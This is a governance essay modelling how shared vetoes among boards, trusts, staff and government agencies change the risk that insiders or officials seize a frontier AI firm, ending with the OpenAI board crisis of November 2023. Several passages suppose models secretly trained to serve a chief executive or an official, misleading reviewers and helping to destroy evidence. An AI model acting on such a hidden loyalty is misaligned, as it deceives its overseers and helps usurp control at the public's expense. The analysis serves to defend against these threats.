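Forteza and Pereyra apply the model to Latin American presidents who won public support for weakening the other branches. In Venezuela in 1999, 72% of voters backed a constitution that replaced the two-chamber legislature with a single chamber and moved legislative powers to President Hugo Chávez. Rafael Correa won 64% for a similar change in Ecuador in 2008, and Evo Morales won 61% in Bolivia in 2009. These cases include only presidents who succeeded, so we cannot use them to estimate how often strong checks lead to their own removal.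 But they do show that voters can dismantle shared consent when they think it is blocking something urgent.

Both insiders and officials could make this argument about an AI firm. A chief executive might tell shareholders that the trust is preventing a response to a dangerous rival, or a head of state might tell the legislature that private boards are obstructing national defence. Either could be right, but the shareholders and legislators would usually know less about the firm's models than the person asking them for more power.

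### What a firm lacks

Gratton and Morelli distinguish three kinds of check on political decisions in a democracy. Several political actors can veto a decision before it is made, courts and bureaucrats can examine its legality afterwards, and voters can eventually punish the leaders responsible. AI firms also have people who can veto decisions in advance, and they are subject to the courts, but the general public does not vote on their leaders.

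Voters in Persson and colleagues' model can punish both the executive and the legislature. The public can vote out a president who misuses an agency, but not a frontier AI firm's trustees, founders or board. Shareholders can vote, but the founders control most of the vote at Anthropic, and most of the people a seizure would harm own no shares. An agency with a veto would therefore share control with private bodies that answer to different people, or in practice to nobody outside the firm.

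Punishment after the event also loses its force if the seizure succeeds, because the usurper then escapes the punishment that restrains politicians in the model. In the illustration with a single ruler, taking everything was worth 100 because the ruler then lost office. If the ruler could take 100 every year and never face dismissal, this would be worth 500, more than any smaller annual allowance.

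The absence of voters also changes the value of a check that someone can bypass. *Political Accountability Under Alternative Institutional Regimes* (Stephenson and Nzelibe, 2008) compares three sets of rules for a president who wants to adopt a risky policy, such as a military intervention: the president has sole authority, needs the consent of Congress, or can choose between asking Congress and acting alone. The president and Congress know the policy's chance of success, but either may be biased for or against it. The voter learns only what they did and whether the policy worked, then decides how strongly to support each of them.

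In this model, voters do better when the president needs Congress's consent than when the president has sole authority, and they do best when asking for consent is optional. Voters can see when a president bypasses Congress, so they can reward or punish unilateral action differently from approved action. This gives them an extra way to discourage bad policies.

Stephenson and Nzelibe also find that requiring Congress's consent doesn't change the overall chance of a new policy. Voters who fear an overly warlike president will punish a failed war more harshly than they reward a successful one, which deters some wars. Once Congress can block wars too, voters punish failure less harshly, and in the model the weaker deterrence exactly offsets the effect of Congress's veto. The general result that an extra veto never makes change easier still holds, because it assumes the other players' incentives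 stay fixed. But the finding suggests that people may watch a firm's executives less closely once they believe an agency is watching them.

*Energy versus Safety* gives a related argument for letting an executive act alone. In its model, an executive whose aims differ from the voters' reveals this by acting alone and then loses the election. Voters are better off letting the executive act alone when the executive and the legislator are about equally likely to share the voters' aims, and sometimes even when the legislator is somewhat more likely to share them.

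Both results assume that the executive cares about a later election. They may apply fairly well to a president's ordinary decisions about AI regulation, but they give little reason to let a chief executive bypass a safety committee or a president bypass a board to seize control of a model. Someone who expects the seizure to protect them from the next election, or who never faces one, has little reason to fear the voters' reaction. Seizures must therefore require consent, and the people who would carry out the order must be willing to disobey it if that consent is missing.

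Part of the economists' mechanism could still work in a firm. In Forteza and Pereyra's basic model, the same politicians stay in office, so the procedure for dividing rents restrains them without any threat of dismissal. This restraint requires only opposed interests, a rule neither side can evade, and no binding side deal between them.

### How large a separate route is too large?

Invented numbers can illustrate how the benefit of a veto compares with the risk of a separate route. Suppose that insiders can seize a firm only if they capture the board, the trust and the staff. Over some fixed period, they have a 0.3 chance of capturing the board, the same chance of capturing the trust, and a 0.5 chance of winning over enough of the staff. If these chances are independent, the insiders' chance of success is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.045. Independence is a generous assumption, since capturing one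 body may make it easier to capture the next.

If a law also requires a government agency to consent, and the insiders have a 0.2 chance of capturing it, their chance of success falls from 0.045 to 0.045 × 0.2 = 0.009. Even if they had a 0.9 chance of capturing the agency, their chance of success would fall slightly, to about 0.041. Adding the agency cannot help the insiders as long as it can only refuse and people in the firm remain as vigilant as before.

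Suppose, though, that the same law lets the agency order the firm to give officials control of a model. Officials might use this power to seize the firm's systems without capturing the board, the trust or the staff. If they have a 0.02 chance of doing so, the total chance of a seizure by either group is about 0.029, still below the original 0.045. If they have a 0.05 chance, the total rises to about 0.059, which is higher than without the law. The law reduces the total chance only if the officials' chance is below about 0.036.

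The general condition uses three symbols:

- a is the chance that insiders capture every private body whose agreement they need.
- g is the chance that they also capture the government agency.
- s is the chance that officials seize control through the separate route that the law adds.

Without the law, the firm avoids a seizure with chance 1 − a. With the law, both the insiders and the officials have to fail, which has a chance of (1 − ag)(1 − s). The law therefore reduces the total risk when (1 − ag)(1 − s) is greater than 1 − a. Rearranging this gives

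s < (a − ag)/(1 − ag).

The numerator is the amount by which the veto lowers the risk from insiders, and the denominator is close to 1 when that risk is small. As a rule of thumb, then, the new route's probability of success must be smaller than the reduction in insider risk.

The limit depends heavily on how strong the private checks already are. In the table, the agency has the same 0.2 chance of capture in every row, and only the private bodies differ.

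| Chances of capturing board, trust and staff | Insider risk without the agency (a) | Insider risk with its veto (ag) | Highest acceptable s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.288 | 0.058 | about 0.244 |
| 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.009 | about 0.036 |
| 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.001 | about 0.004 |

The veto removes four-fifths of the insider risk in each case, but the firm with the strongest private checks has little risk to remove. A separate route with a 0.01 chance of success would raise the total risk at that firm from 0.005 to about 0.011. At the firm in the middle row, the same law would cut the total from 0.045 to about 0.019. One statute could therefore lower the risk at a badly governed firm and raise it at a well-governed one, even if the agency treated both identically.

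These limits would change if obedient AI systems replaced the staff, as Forethought fears. The 0.5 for staff in the bottom row would become 1, the insider risk would double to 0.01, and the highest acceptable s would rise to about 0.008. The case for a government veto would be stronger, but the law would still need to keep the separate route very narrow.

The calculation treats a seizure by insiders and a seizure by officials as equally bad. The limit on s should be roughly halved if officials would do twice as much harm, perhaps because they also command the police and the army, and raised if insiders would do more. The probabilities don't measure harm, so choosing these weights requires a separate judgement about consequences.

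### Counting only what the law adds

Officials can already put pressure on firms through investigations, government contracts, emergency powers and threats. An assessment of a new law should not count the risk from these existing routes against it. Suppose officials already have a 0.03 chance of seizing the firm through them, and the law adds a new route with a 0.01 chance of success. The law lowers the total risk from about 0.074 to about 0.048, but an analyst who attributed the combined chance of about 0.04 to the law would reject it, because the limit in the main example is 0.036.

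This is because the chance that the existing official routes fail multiplies the firm's chance of staying safe both before and after the law. It therefore cancels out of the comparison, leaving only s, the chance of success through the added route.

An estimate of s still has to include any help the law gives to older methods. A licensing agency might collect information about a firm's security that makes a later raid easier, or get staff used to obeying calls from officials. A well-drafted law could have the opposite effect by making a public, reviewable procedure the only lawful way to give the firm orders, which would give engineers and directors firmer grounds to refuse a private demand. If this reduced the existing official risk from 0.03 to 0.01 and opened no new route, the total would fall to about 0.019.

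Requiring private consent to official orders also lowers s, by turning the separate route into another case of shared consent. Suppose a head of state has a 0.2 chance of capturing the agency. If the agency can give binding orders by itself and the firm always obeys, s is also 0.2, more than five times the limit. If the order also needs the board's agreement, and officials have a 0.3 chance of getting it improperly, s falls to 0.06, which is still too high. If the trust must agree too, and officials have the same 0.3 chance of getting its agreement improperly, s falls to 0.018, which is within the limit.

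However, officials may be able to pressure a board into consenting much more easily than insiders can. A director who would refuse a bribe from the chief executive might give way when a prosecutor threatens them with prison. If officials had a 0.9 chance of getting consent from the board and the same chance with the trust, s would be about 0.16 despite the two extra consents required. Madison's conditions apply to the private bodies too, because directors need lawyers, courts and public support to refuse an official and survive the consequences.

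Requiring private consent also has a drawback, since insiders could refuse a legitimate order aimed at their own misconduct. The requirement makes most sense when an order would give officials control of the firm's systems. If an order only stops insiders from using those systems, officials can take much less for themselves.

### Evidence from countries

The formal models and the break-even calculation suggest that shared consent should make abuse harder, but neither measures how much. The closest statistical evidence comes from comparisons of countries. Political scientists classified the governments of 35 emerging democracies by number of veto players, following Tsebelis's approach and using data they had gathered. They found higher levels of the rule of law in systems with multiple veto players.

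They had predicted this from a model of bribery. As the number of veto players grows, politicians find it harder to collude in accepting bribes, so they gain less from keeping the law weak and have more reason to vote to strengthen it. The insiders in the calculation face a similar problem, since each additional body is one more group to corrupt.

In the same comparison, presidential systems had lower levels of the rule of law than parliamentary ones, whatever their number of veto players. This gives some reason to doubt that separate offices are enough to protect the rule of law, because presidential constitutions usually separate the executive from the legislature more sharply than parliamentary ones, under which the legislature can generally remove the government.

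In *Endogenous Presidentialism*, Robinson and Torvik offer a possible explanation. They assume that presidents have more power over their own coalitions than prime ministers have over theirs, and conclude that a presidential system need not have more checks and balances than a parliamentary one, despite its separation of powers. A president who can ignore coalition partners or rule by decree has a separate power to act, while a prime minister who needs those partners' votes depends on shared consent. The country comparison fits this explanation but does not test it directly.

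Data on public spending are more favourable to presidential systems. Among democracies in the late 1980s and early 1990s, central governments were smaller in presidential systems after economists adjusted for income, trade, the share of older people and ethnic and linguistic divisions. Persson and colleagues had given a theoretical reason to expect this, since politicians who answer separately to voters find it harder to collude. But a small budget is an imperfect sign of honest government, because the same body of theory predicts that presidential systems will spend less on everything, including public services that voters want.

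Causation is hard to establish in either comparison. More veto players may strengthen the rule of law, but a strong rule of law may also stop leaders from abolishing veto players, which several of the Latin American presidents did. Countries with divided governments also differ from others in their history, parties and courts, and these influences are difficult to separate with only 35 countries. Rule-of-law scores also often rely on the judgement of experts or survey respondents, who may rate a country partly by how its constitution looks.

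The result does not carry over directly to firms. The veto players in the country data are political actors in democracies, and voters can eventually punish most of them. The data include no close counterpart to an arrangement that combines a private trust, a board and a state agency. Everyday corruption is also common enough to affect a country's score, whereas the seizure of a frontier AI firm would be rare and perhaps irreversible. The evidence moderately supports the idea that several bodies are harder to corrupt than one. It helps very little in estimating s, because a count of veto players does not record what each can do alone. To estimate s, an analyst would have to read the particular statute and work out which orders an agency could give, who would carry them out, and whether anyone could refuse.

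## Whether the veto holders are independent of one another

The break-even calculation multiplied the chances of capturing the board, the trust and the staff. That is correct only if capturing one makes it no easier to capture the others. At a real firm, capturing one probably would make the others easier to capture, because they rely on some of the same people, money and information.

### What a common cause does to the risk

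Suppose a usurper needs the consent of four bodies and has a 0.2 chance of capturing each. If the captures are independent, the usurper has a 0.2⁴ = 0.0016 chance of capturing all four, or 1 in 625.

Now suppose that a single event would deliver all four bodies at once, and that this event has a 0.05 chance of happening. The overall chance of capturing each body stays at 0.2, so the chance of capturing it without the event must be slightly lower, at 0.15 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.158. The usurper can succeed through the event or by capturing the four bodies separately, which gives a total chance of

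0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158⁴ ≈ 0.051.

This is about 32 times higher than before, although no single body has become easier to capture, so assessing the bodies one at a time would not reveal any difference.

| Bodies that must consent | Chance of capturing all, if independent | Chance of capturing all, with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.074 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.054 |
| 4 | 0.0016 | 0.0506 |
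| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.0501 |

When the bodies are independent, each new one divides the risk by five. With the common cause, the risk levels off just above 0.05, because adding exposed bodies cannot reduce it below the chance of the event itself. A fifth exposed body would only bring the risk down to 0.05, even if nobody could capture it in any other way. A fifth body that the event could not reach would cut the risk to about 0.010 if the usurper had the usual 0.2 chance of capturing it, and to about 0.025 if that chance were 0.5. A mediocre check that the event cannot reach can therefore reduce the risk far more than an excellent one that shares the others' weakness.

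The same reasoning applies to a government agency that joins three private bodies. If the event can reach all four, the agency's veto lowers the risk only from 0.054 to 0.051. The usurper has a 0.2 chance of capturing the agency overall, but a 0.94 chance when it has already captured the three private bodies. The break-even calculation should use 0.94 for the agency.

### Where a common cause could come from

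One official may have power over several veto holders. A head of state who appoints the head of a licensing agency might also choose the prosecutors who could charge a firm's directors. Bodies inside a firm can be even less independent. Someone who gained control of OpenAI's foundation could replace the commercial board, so the two bodies count as one veto holder.

Veto holders may also be subject to pressure from the same investors. When OpenAI's investors wanted Altman back in 2023, the employees had a similar interest because they held equity. A fall in a firm's share price hurts founders, staff and any director who owns shares, so anyone who can credibly threaten the price has leverage over all of them. Anthropic's trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, which should protect them from this pressure.

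Public contracts could give officials the same kind of influence. If a firm earned much of its income from the state, its directors and employees would all have reason to avoid offending the government, and the officials who award the contracts might also control the agency. The agency's veto would then add a veto holder that answers to the same officials who already influence the others.

An emergency claim could win over several bodies without anyone being corrupt. If officials announced that a rival power was weeks away from an attack, the evidence would probably be secret, and the board, the trust and the agency would each have to decide whether to believe it. Some might refuse. Suppose an emergency has a 0.1 chance of happening and raises the chance of winning over each body from 0.15 to 0.65. Each body's overall chance is still 0.2, but the chance of winning over all four is about 0.018,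 or 11 times what it would be if they were independent. Adding a fifth body that heard the same claim would lower this to about 0.012, so it would help more than in the earlier example but much less than adding an independent body.

Finally, all the bodies might ask the same AI system for advice. *Multiregulation and Development* (Laffont, 2000) gives a formula for two reviewers who must both accept a project. If each independently has a chance p of accepting a bad project, both accept it with chance p², so when p is 0.2 the chance is 0.04. But if both reviewers follow the same AI system, and it approves one in five bad projects, the chance is 0.2, the same as with one reviewer. If the firm itself made the system, insiders could have trained it to mislead both reviewers, which is a version of the secret loyalty that Forethought describes.

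Frontier AI firms are too new for anyone to estimate the chance of such events from past cases, and the 0.05 in the main example is invented. But the conclusion does not require a chance that high. If a common cause had only a 0.005 chance of happening, the usurper would be four times as likely to capture all four bodies as it would be if they were independent.

### How extra guards can make a nuclear site less safe

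After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the United States Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned that adding guards could increase the risk of an attack through common failures, reduced effort by each guard, and greater risk-taking by managers. Each of these problems might also affect a board that expects the government to object to a dangerous proposal.

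Institutional Investor's *Fail safe operations failing to be safe* recounts Sagan's example of adding two engines to an aircraft, which makes it less likely to lose all its engines but more likely to have one that explodes and destroys it. If each engine had a 0.01 chance of stopping and a 0.0001 chance of exploding (invented numbers), the chance of a crash would be about 0.0003 with two engines and about 0.0004 with four, nearly all of the latter from explosions. Adding guards can be dangerous in the same way, because each new guard might be working for the attackers. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded facilities outside the nuclear industry. The figure leaves out the thefts that guards prevented, so it does not show that they do more harm than good.

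If an agency can only refuse, a corrupt official there can give the agency's consent but not the board's, and so cannot approve anything alone. The danger comes from what agency staff know and have access to. If the directors had asked about the procedure for dismissing the chief executive, an official might warn the executive. An official might also copy a model while inspecting it. A board that relied on the agency would give a corrupt official more opportunities to do such things.

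Reduced effort is a more direct threat to such a board. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* explains it through the bystander effect, in which people do less because they expect others to act. A director who expects the agency to object has less reason to study a long technical proposal, or to anger the chief executive by voting against it. Agency staff, in turn, may take the board's approval as a sign that the people who know the firm best saw no problem. The worst case is that the directors expect the agency to object to something it has no power to review. It would help if the board and the agency each had to record their views before seeing the other's.

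Complacency would cancel out the benefit of the veto only if people relaxed a great deal. In the break-even example, the agency's veto reduced the insiders' overall chance from 0.045 to 0.009. Suppose the board, the trust and the staff then become complacent, and the chances of capturing them rise from 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7. The insiders' overall chance becomes 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.050, slightly higher than without the agency. The combined chance of capturing the private bodies has to rise fivefold to cancel a veto from an agency with a 0.2 chance of capture. If insiders had a 0.5 chance of capturing the agency, the combined chance would only have to double.

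Greater risk-taking can increase the harm a seizure would do. Ghaffarzadegan describes managers who start more risky projects because they feel secure. A board that trusts the government to catch abuses might let the chief executive replace more engineers with AI systems, or give a small team wider access to the strongest models. Anyone who later captured both the board and the agency would then control more powerful systems, with fewer people left to refuse orders. Multiplying the chances of capture doesn't account for this added harm.

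### How strong is the evidence for these effects?

Sagan's warning depends on how strong the effects are assumed to be. In one of his illustrations, a lone guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each additional guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. If those chances are independent, two guards stop 84% of attacks, five stop 56%, and six stop none. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn 2004) changes only the penalty, multiplying every guard's chance by 0.85 for each guard added. Five guards then stop about 92% of attacks, and adding more never makes the force collapse. With a multiplier of 0.95, a growing force soon stops almost every attack. Bunn notes that no public data could settle which version is closer to the truth.

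He also points out that extra guards can make each guard more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might persuade them to stay and fight. Similarly, a director who expects support from the government may be more willing to vote against a powerful chief executive. A government veto may therefore strengthen a board whose directors would otherwise stay silent out of fear, but weaken one whose directors are lazy and would do even less.

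Ghaffarzadegan simulated all three of Sagan's mechanisms in a model where managers start with eight guards, need ten, and keep hiring until people feel safe. When hiring outpaced the managers' ability to supervise the guards, infiltrators got in and security fell before it had reached the desired level. Managers responded by hiring still more guards. Reduced effort and greater risk-taking did not make hiring backfire by themselves, though reduced effort worsened the damage from infiltration. Hiring worked when supervision grew with the force.

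These results come from equations that Ghaffarzadegan chose, without data from real guard forces. Still, the remedy seems sensible for an agency with access to frontier models, which would need to vet its staff and record what they do. Bunn adds that a larger force can apply a two-person rule, so nobody is alone where one traitor could cause a catastrophe. People who handle nuclear weapons routinely work this way, and an agency could require two inspectors for any access to a model.

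### Why checks can make an official cheaper to bribe

The calculations so far fix the chance of capturing each body in advance. But the chance depends partly on what its members would accept in return for their consent, and a check can change that price. Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik (2013), in *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?*, argue that checks can make a politician cheaper to bribe. Their model has a poor majority, a rich minority, a president and a single legislator, and it proceeds as follows:

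1. Voters decide in a referendum whether to have checks and balances.
2. They elect the president and the legislator.
3. Everyone learns whether the rich have managed to organize. If they have, they offer bribes in return for particular policies.
4. The president sets taxes, payments to each group and the politicians' rents. If there are checks, the legislator can then change how the two politicians divide the rents.

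Politicians care about the income group they come from, and voters elect them from the poor majority. They also want money for themselves, but value each extra unit less than the one before. With checks in place, the legislator would take any rents for himself, so the president leaves none and gives all the tax revenue to the poor. Without checks, the president keeps some of the revenue and gives the poor the rest.

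An example with invented numbers shows why this affects bribery. Suppose the government collects 100 in taxes, and the president's satisfaction is 10 times the square root of their own money, plus 1 for every unit the poor receive. Without checks, the president does best by keeping 25 and giving the poor 75. Another unit of money would then add only about 0.99 to the president's satisfaction, less than the 1 lost by taking a unit from the poor. The rich would have to pay the president more than one unit for each unit they gained, so they do not offer a bribe.

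With checks, the president has no rents and the poor receive 100. The first unit of a bribe is now worth 10 to the president, who would take up to 10 units from the poor in return. The best deal for the rich is to pay 25 and have the president divert 50 from the poor to them. The president is as well off as before, the rich gain 25 after paying the bribe, and the poor lose half their money.

Poor voters therefore choose between a certain 75 without checks and, with checks, either 100 if the rich fail to organize or 50 if they succeed. They prefer to remove the checks if the rich have more than a 0.5 chance of organizing. Acemoglu and colleagues offer this as an explanation for the votes in Venezuela, Ecuador and Bolivia that strengthened presidents. They found many complaints in those countries that a wealthy elite controlled politicians, but they acknowledge that the presidents never explicitly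 said in their speeches that checks make a president cheaper to buy. The case studies are better evidence that people feared elite control than that this mechanism explains their fear.

An extension of the model adds a judge. An honest judge who sometimes discovers bribes makes successful bribery less likely, which gives voters more reason to keep the checks. Even a corrupt judge can help if the rich have to bribe both the judge and the president. In the numerical example, the rich would then do best to offer each of them 6.25, and the poor would lose 25 instead of 50. But a judge who belongs to the rich group already gains from the diversion and needs no bribe, so they are in effect an absorbed veto player.

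In the model, therefore, taking away an official's income makes their consent cheaper to buy, but requiring a second person's consent makes the same favour more expensive.

### Why dividing regulators can make bribery harder

Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, reach a more favourable conclusion about dividing power. In their model, regulators who collect information about a firm may hide it from the government in return for a bribe. Splitting this work between several regulators can limit how much each can gain from colluding with the firm.

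In a simplified example with invented numbers, a firm has two embarrassing facts to hide. It gains 100 if both stay hidden, 30 if only one does, and nothing if both come out. A single regulator who knows both can ask for up to 100 to keep quiet, so the government would have to offer a reward of about 100 for honesty.

If two regulators each know one fact, neither can be sure how much their silence is worth to the firm, because it is worth 70 if the other also keeps quiet but only 30 if the other reports. A regulator who wants to make an offer the firm will accept in either case can therefore ask for no more than 30. The government can keep both honest with rewards of slightly more than 30 each, or about 60 in total.

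Laffont and Martimort state that their result holds as long as the regulators make safe offers, meaning ones that the firm would accept whatever its circumstances. A regulator who gambled and asked for 70 might make the smaller reward ineffective.

Laffont thinks the major weakness of such arguments is a different assumption, that the regulators do not collude. If they cooperated perfectly, they could sell their joint silence for 100, and the government would be no better off than with a single regulator. He thinks the government can make collusion harder by controlling what each regulator knows about the other's work, because regulators find it harder to agree on a deal when neither knows what the other has to sell. He also warns against having bodies supervise each other, because each can then overlook the other's misconduct as a favour.

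Laffont and Meleu (2001) argue in *Separation of powers and development* that the conditions that make separating powers more valuable in developing countries also make it more expensive to implement. A badly governed AI firm might present the same difficulty, because it would gain the most from independent supervisors but its leaders would also find it easiest to get them to collude.

### Which assumptions fit trustees, staff and officials?

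The two models disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about how officials are rewarded for honesty. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, checks take away the president's rents and nobody replaces them with legitimate pay. In Laffont and Martimort's, a government that is not corrupt rewards regulators for reporting what they find. The regulators also know less about each other than the rich know about the president, which makes a corrupt deal harder to arrange. The form of the check matters less, since Acemoglu and colleagues report the same results when the legislature can veto the whole policy.

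Trustees with no financial interest in a company resemble the president who has no rents, so money might tempt them more than it would tempt a founder worth billions. But a trustee may have a comfortable income from elsewhere, and Acemoglu and colleagues note that wealthy politicians may be harder to bribe. Giving trustees shares would make them more expensive to bribe, but it would also expose them to the same pressure from the share price as the founders and staff. A generous fixed fee that insiders cannot change would make bribes less attractive without adding that pressure.

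Staff fit the model of divided regulators more closely. Each engineer may know only part of a plan, and someone who agrees to stay silent cannot be sure that a colleague will do the same. Rewards or legal protection for whistleblowers would exploit this uncertainty. But colleagues often talk to and trust one another, which makes it easier for them to hide something together, and executives control their pay. The check would also weaken if AI systems took over so much of the work that only two or three people knew about the plan.

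Whether officials are independent of one another depends on who is attempting the seizure. The head of state, the legislature or a court could each serve as the honest government that rewards regulators for reporting if insiders try to bribe an agency. If the head of state is the usurper, he or she may reward regulators for silence instead. Two agencies under that head of state would add little protection, however carefully a law divided their work. An agency that answers to the legislature, or to a different level of government, would be more useful.

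### How to test for independence

An investigator can learn a lot about independence by asking who appoints, pays, informs and can remove each body. The table gives possible answers for a hypothetical firm.

| Body | Who appoints its members | Who pays them | Who informs them | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Trust | Firm | Chief executive | Trust |
| Trust | Existing trustees | Endowment | Chief executive | Court |
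| Staff | Chief executive | Firm | Chief executive | Chief executive |
| Agency | Head of state | Legislature | Chief executive | Head of state |

Every body in the firm gets its information only from the chief executive, so one convincing false report could deceive them all, even though four different people or groups choose their members. Adding a fifth body would not solve this if it relied on the same report. Giving one of the existing bodies its own access to engineers and computer records would help more. Letting a member of another body observe board meetings would also help a little, since that member could hear directly what the executives tell the directors.

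The answers also need updating as circumstances change. In this example, the head of state has direct influence over only the agency. If the government became the firm's largest customer, the firm's ability to pay its directors and staff would depend partly on the state, and the head of state would have some influence over three of the four bodies. Changes in ownership or in the trust's endowment could have a similar effect without changing anyone's formal powers.

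The power to remove an agency head deserves as much attention as the power to appoint one. An official who appoints an agency head for a fixed term and cannot dismiss them early has much less influence over them than one who can dismiss them at any time. The appointee may still feel grateful, but does not have to keep pleasing the official to stay in the job.

Past decisions give weaker evidence, because two bodies that always object to the same proposals may share a hidden influence, or the proposals may have been bad. Exercises avoid this problem because the organizers know the right answer in advance. Bunn describes tests at American nuclear sites in which mock attackers try to break in. A firm could similarly send its board and the agency a forged request for access to a model and see who approves it.

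Random exercises would be a poor way to detect a rare common cause. In 40 exercises, two independent bodies that each fail 20% of the time would fail together 1.6 times on average. With the common cause from the main example, the average would be 2.9, a difference that chance could easily produce. Simulating the suspected cause would be more informative, for instance by sending every body the same request with a false emergency claim and counting how many approve it without checking the claim. Bunn cautions that people behave differently when they know they are being tested, and he wants teams independent of the guards to design the exercises. Boards and agencies should not design their own tests either.

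## Which decisions a veto should cover

Even an agency that nobody has captured can help a usurper if the law requires its consent to remove them, because the usurper stays in power while the agency decides. The effect of a veto on seizures of power therefore depends on which acts need consent, as well as on who gives it.

### How a veto can protect a seizure

A veto protects whatever arrangement is already in place. For a firm that someone might seize, this has the following consequences:

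1. People who don't yet control a firm have to change the status quo to gain control.
2. Once they have control, their control is the status quo, and other people have to change it to remove them.
3. A veto over the steps that give someone control therefore hinders a seizure, while a veto over the steps that take control away protects a seizure that has already happened.

The argument is weakest in assuming that a usurper needs a change somebody could veto. A chief executive who secretly trains models to obey his or her orders never submits a proposal for anyone to reject. A veto over new powers works best against people who have to act openly, for instance because their engineers won't cooperate without proof of approval.

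A veto over removal does not have this limitation, because directors who want to remove a usurper will normally follow the rules even when the usurper breaks or evades them. If a statute makes a dismissal ineffective until an agency approves it, honest directors will wait for approval, and banks, courts and staff will treat the chief executive as still in office. A veto placed on the wrong decision can therefore restrict the directors defending the firm more than it restricts the usurper.

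### Acts that enlarge power and acts that protect against it

A power-enlarging act lets someone do more without other people's agreement than they could before. Examples include giving a chief executive private access to the strongest model, letting founders choose the trustees who are supposed to check them, and handing a copy of a model to a head of state's staff. A protective act stops or undoes a seizure of power, for example by dismissing an executive, halting a model, refusing an unlawful order or informing the public.

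Some decisions both remove and grant power, as when directors dismiss the chief executive and give the job to one of themselves. It would help to treat the dismissal and the appointment as separate decisions. The board could remove the chief executive without outside consent, but would need consent to appoint a permanent successor or to give an interim one any unusual powers.

Halting a model can also enlarge someone's power if the halt has exceptions. Switching it off for everyone is protective, but exempting the head of state's staff gives them an advantage. An order to hand a model to an official for safekeeping also enlarges that official's power, so it should need consent too.

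### How many bodies should have to agree to a halt?

In the earlier example, four independent bodies each have a 0.2 chance of capture. If a protective act needs the agreement of all four, the usurper can block it by capturing one, so the chance that the act is available is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. If any uncaptured body can act alone, the usurper has to capture all four to block the act, and the chance that it is available rises to 1 − 0.2⁴, or about 0.998.

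The drawback is that any one body can also halt the firm wrongly. If each of the four has a 0.05 chance of doing so over the same period, the chance of at least one wrongful halt is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 0.19. The table also shows the options in between.

| Bodies that must agree to a halt | Chance that a halt is available when needed | Chance of a wrongful halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.19 |
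| 2 | 0.973 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 0.819 | 0.0005 |
| 4 | 0.410 | below 0.0001 |

The best option depends on how much worse a seizure is than a wrongful halt. Suppose there is a 0.01 chance that someone attempts a seizure during the period, and that a halt would defeat the attempt. Requiring two bodies instead of four is then worthwhile if a seizure is more than about 2.5 times as harmful as a wrongful halt. Requiring one instead of two is worthwhile only if a seizure is more than about 670 times as harmful. A seizure might be that much worse than a wrongful halt of a few days, but this is harder to believe if the halt lasted a year and let a reckless competitor take the lead.

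These figures assume that every uncaptured body knows about the seizure. If each has only an even chance of noticing it, the chance that at least one can act falls from 0.998 to about 0.87. A common cause, such as the earlier example of an event with a 0.05 chance of capturing all four bodies at once, would instead lower it to about 0.95. A shared false alarm would make wrongful halts by two bodies more common than the table shows.

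### A model with a secret loyalty

Suppose a trust discovers that a firm's models secretly serve the chief executive. The trustees show the evidence to the board, which votes to dismiss the chief executive. But a statute requires government approval for the dismissal, and the responsible agency has 60 days to decide.

If the chief executive has captured the agency, they will keep their job. An honest agency will want to examine the models and will probably let the chief executive respond. Meanwhile, the chief executive still controls the firm's computers and has models that will help them destroy evidence or make copies. They may need less than 60 days to reach a point where no one can stop them.

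The board could suspend the chief executive at once and let a court or the agency review the decision afterwards. A defender of the approval requirement could reply that an ambitious colleague might have planted the evidence, and that the dismissal could itself be part of a seizure. This is a good reason for outside review, but waiting for it could use up the last chance to act, while a mistaken suspension would only keep the chief executive out of the job for a few weeks.

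Now suppose that the model secretly serves the official who heads the agency. Several government departments use it, and because a sudden withdrawal could disrupt public services, the firm needs the agency's consent before it withdraws or alters a model that the government relies on. When the firm's engineers discover the secret loyalty, only the official who benefits from it can approve the repair. By applying for consent, they would also reveal to the official that they had found out.

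This version is worse in that the disloyal official has no reason ever to let the firm repair the model, whereas an honest agency would eventually have let the board dismiss the chief executive. The firm needs to be able to halt the model and warn somebody who does not answer to the official, such as a court or the legislature. Its executives could abuse that freedom by falsely alleging a secret loyalty to escape legitimate supervision, so someone independent of both the firm and the official should review the halt.

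### OpenAI's crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's board did not need anyone else's consent to dismiss Altman in 2023. On 17 November the directors of the non-profit, which then governed the whole company, removed him as chief executive and as a director. They said in a statement that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, which had made their job harder (OpenAI, 2023).

The four remaining directors were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three independent directors who held no equity in OpenAI. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Greg Brockman lost the board chairmanship, though the directors expected him to stay at the company. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

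Murati then championed the effort to bring Altman and Brockman back, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. After two days the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the company that became the streaming service Twitch. On 20 November Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research unit, The Guardian reported. The move gave OpenAI's staff somewhere else to work under the same leaders.

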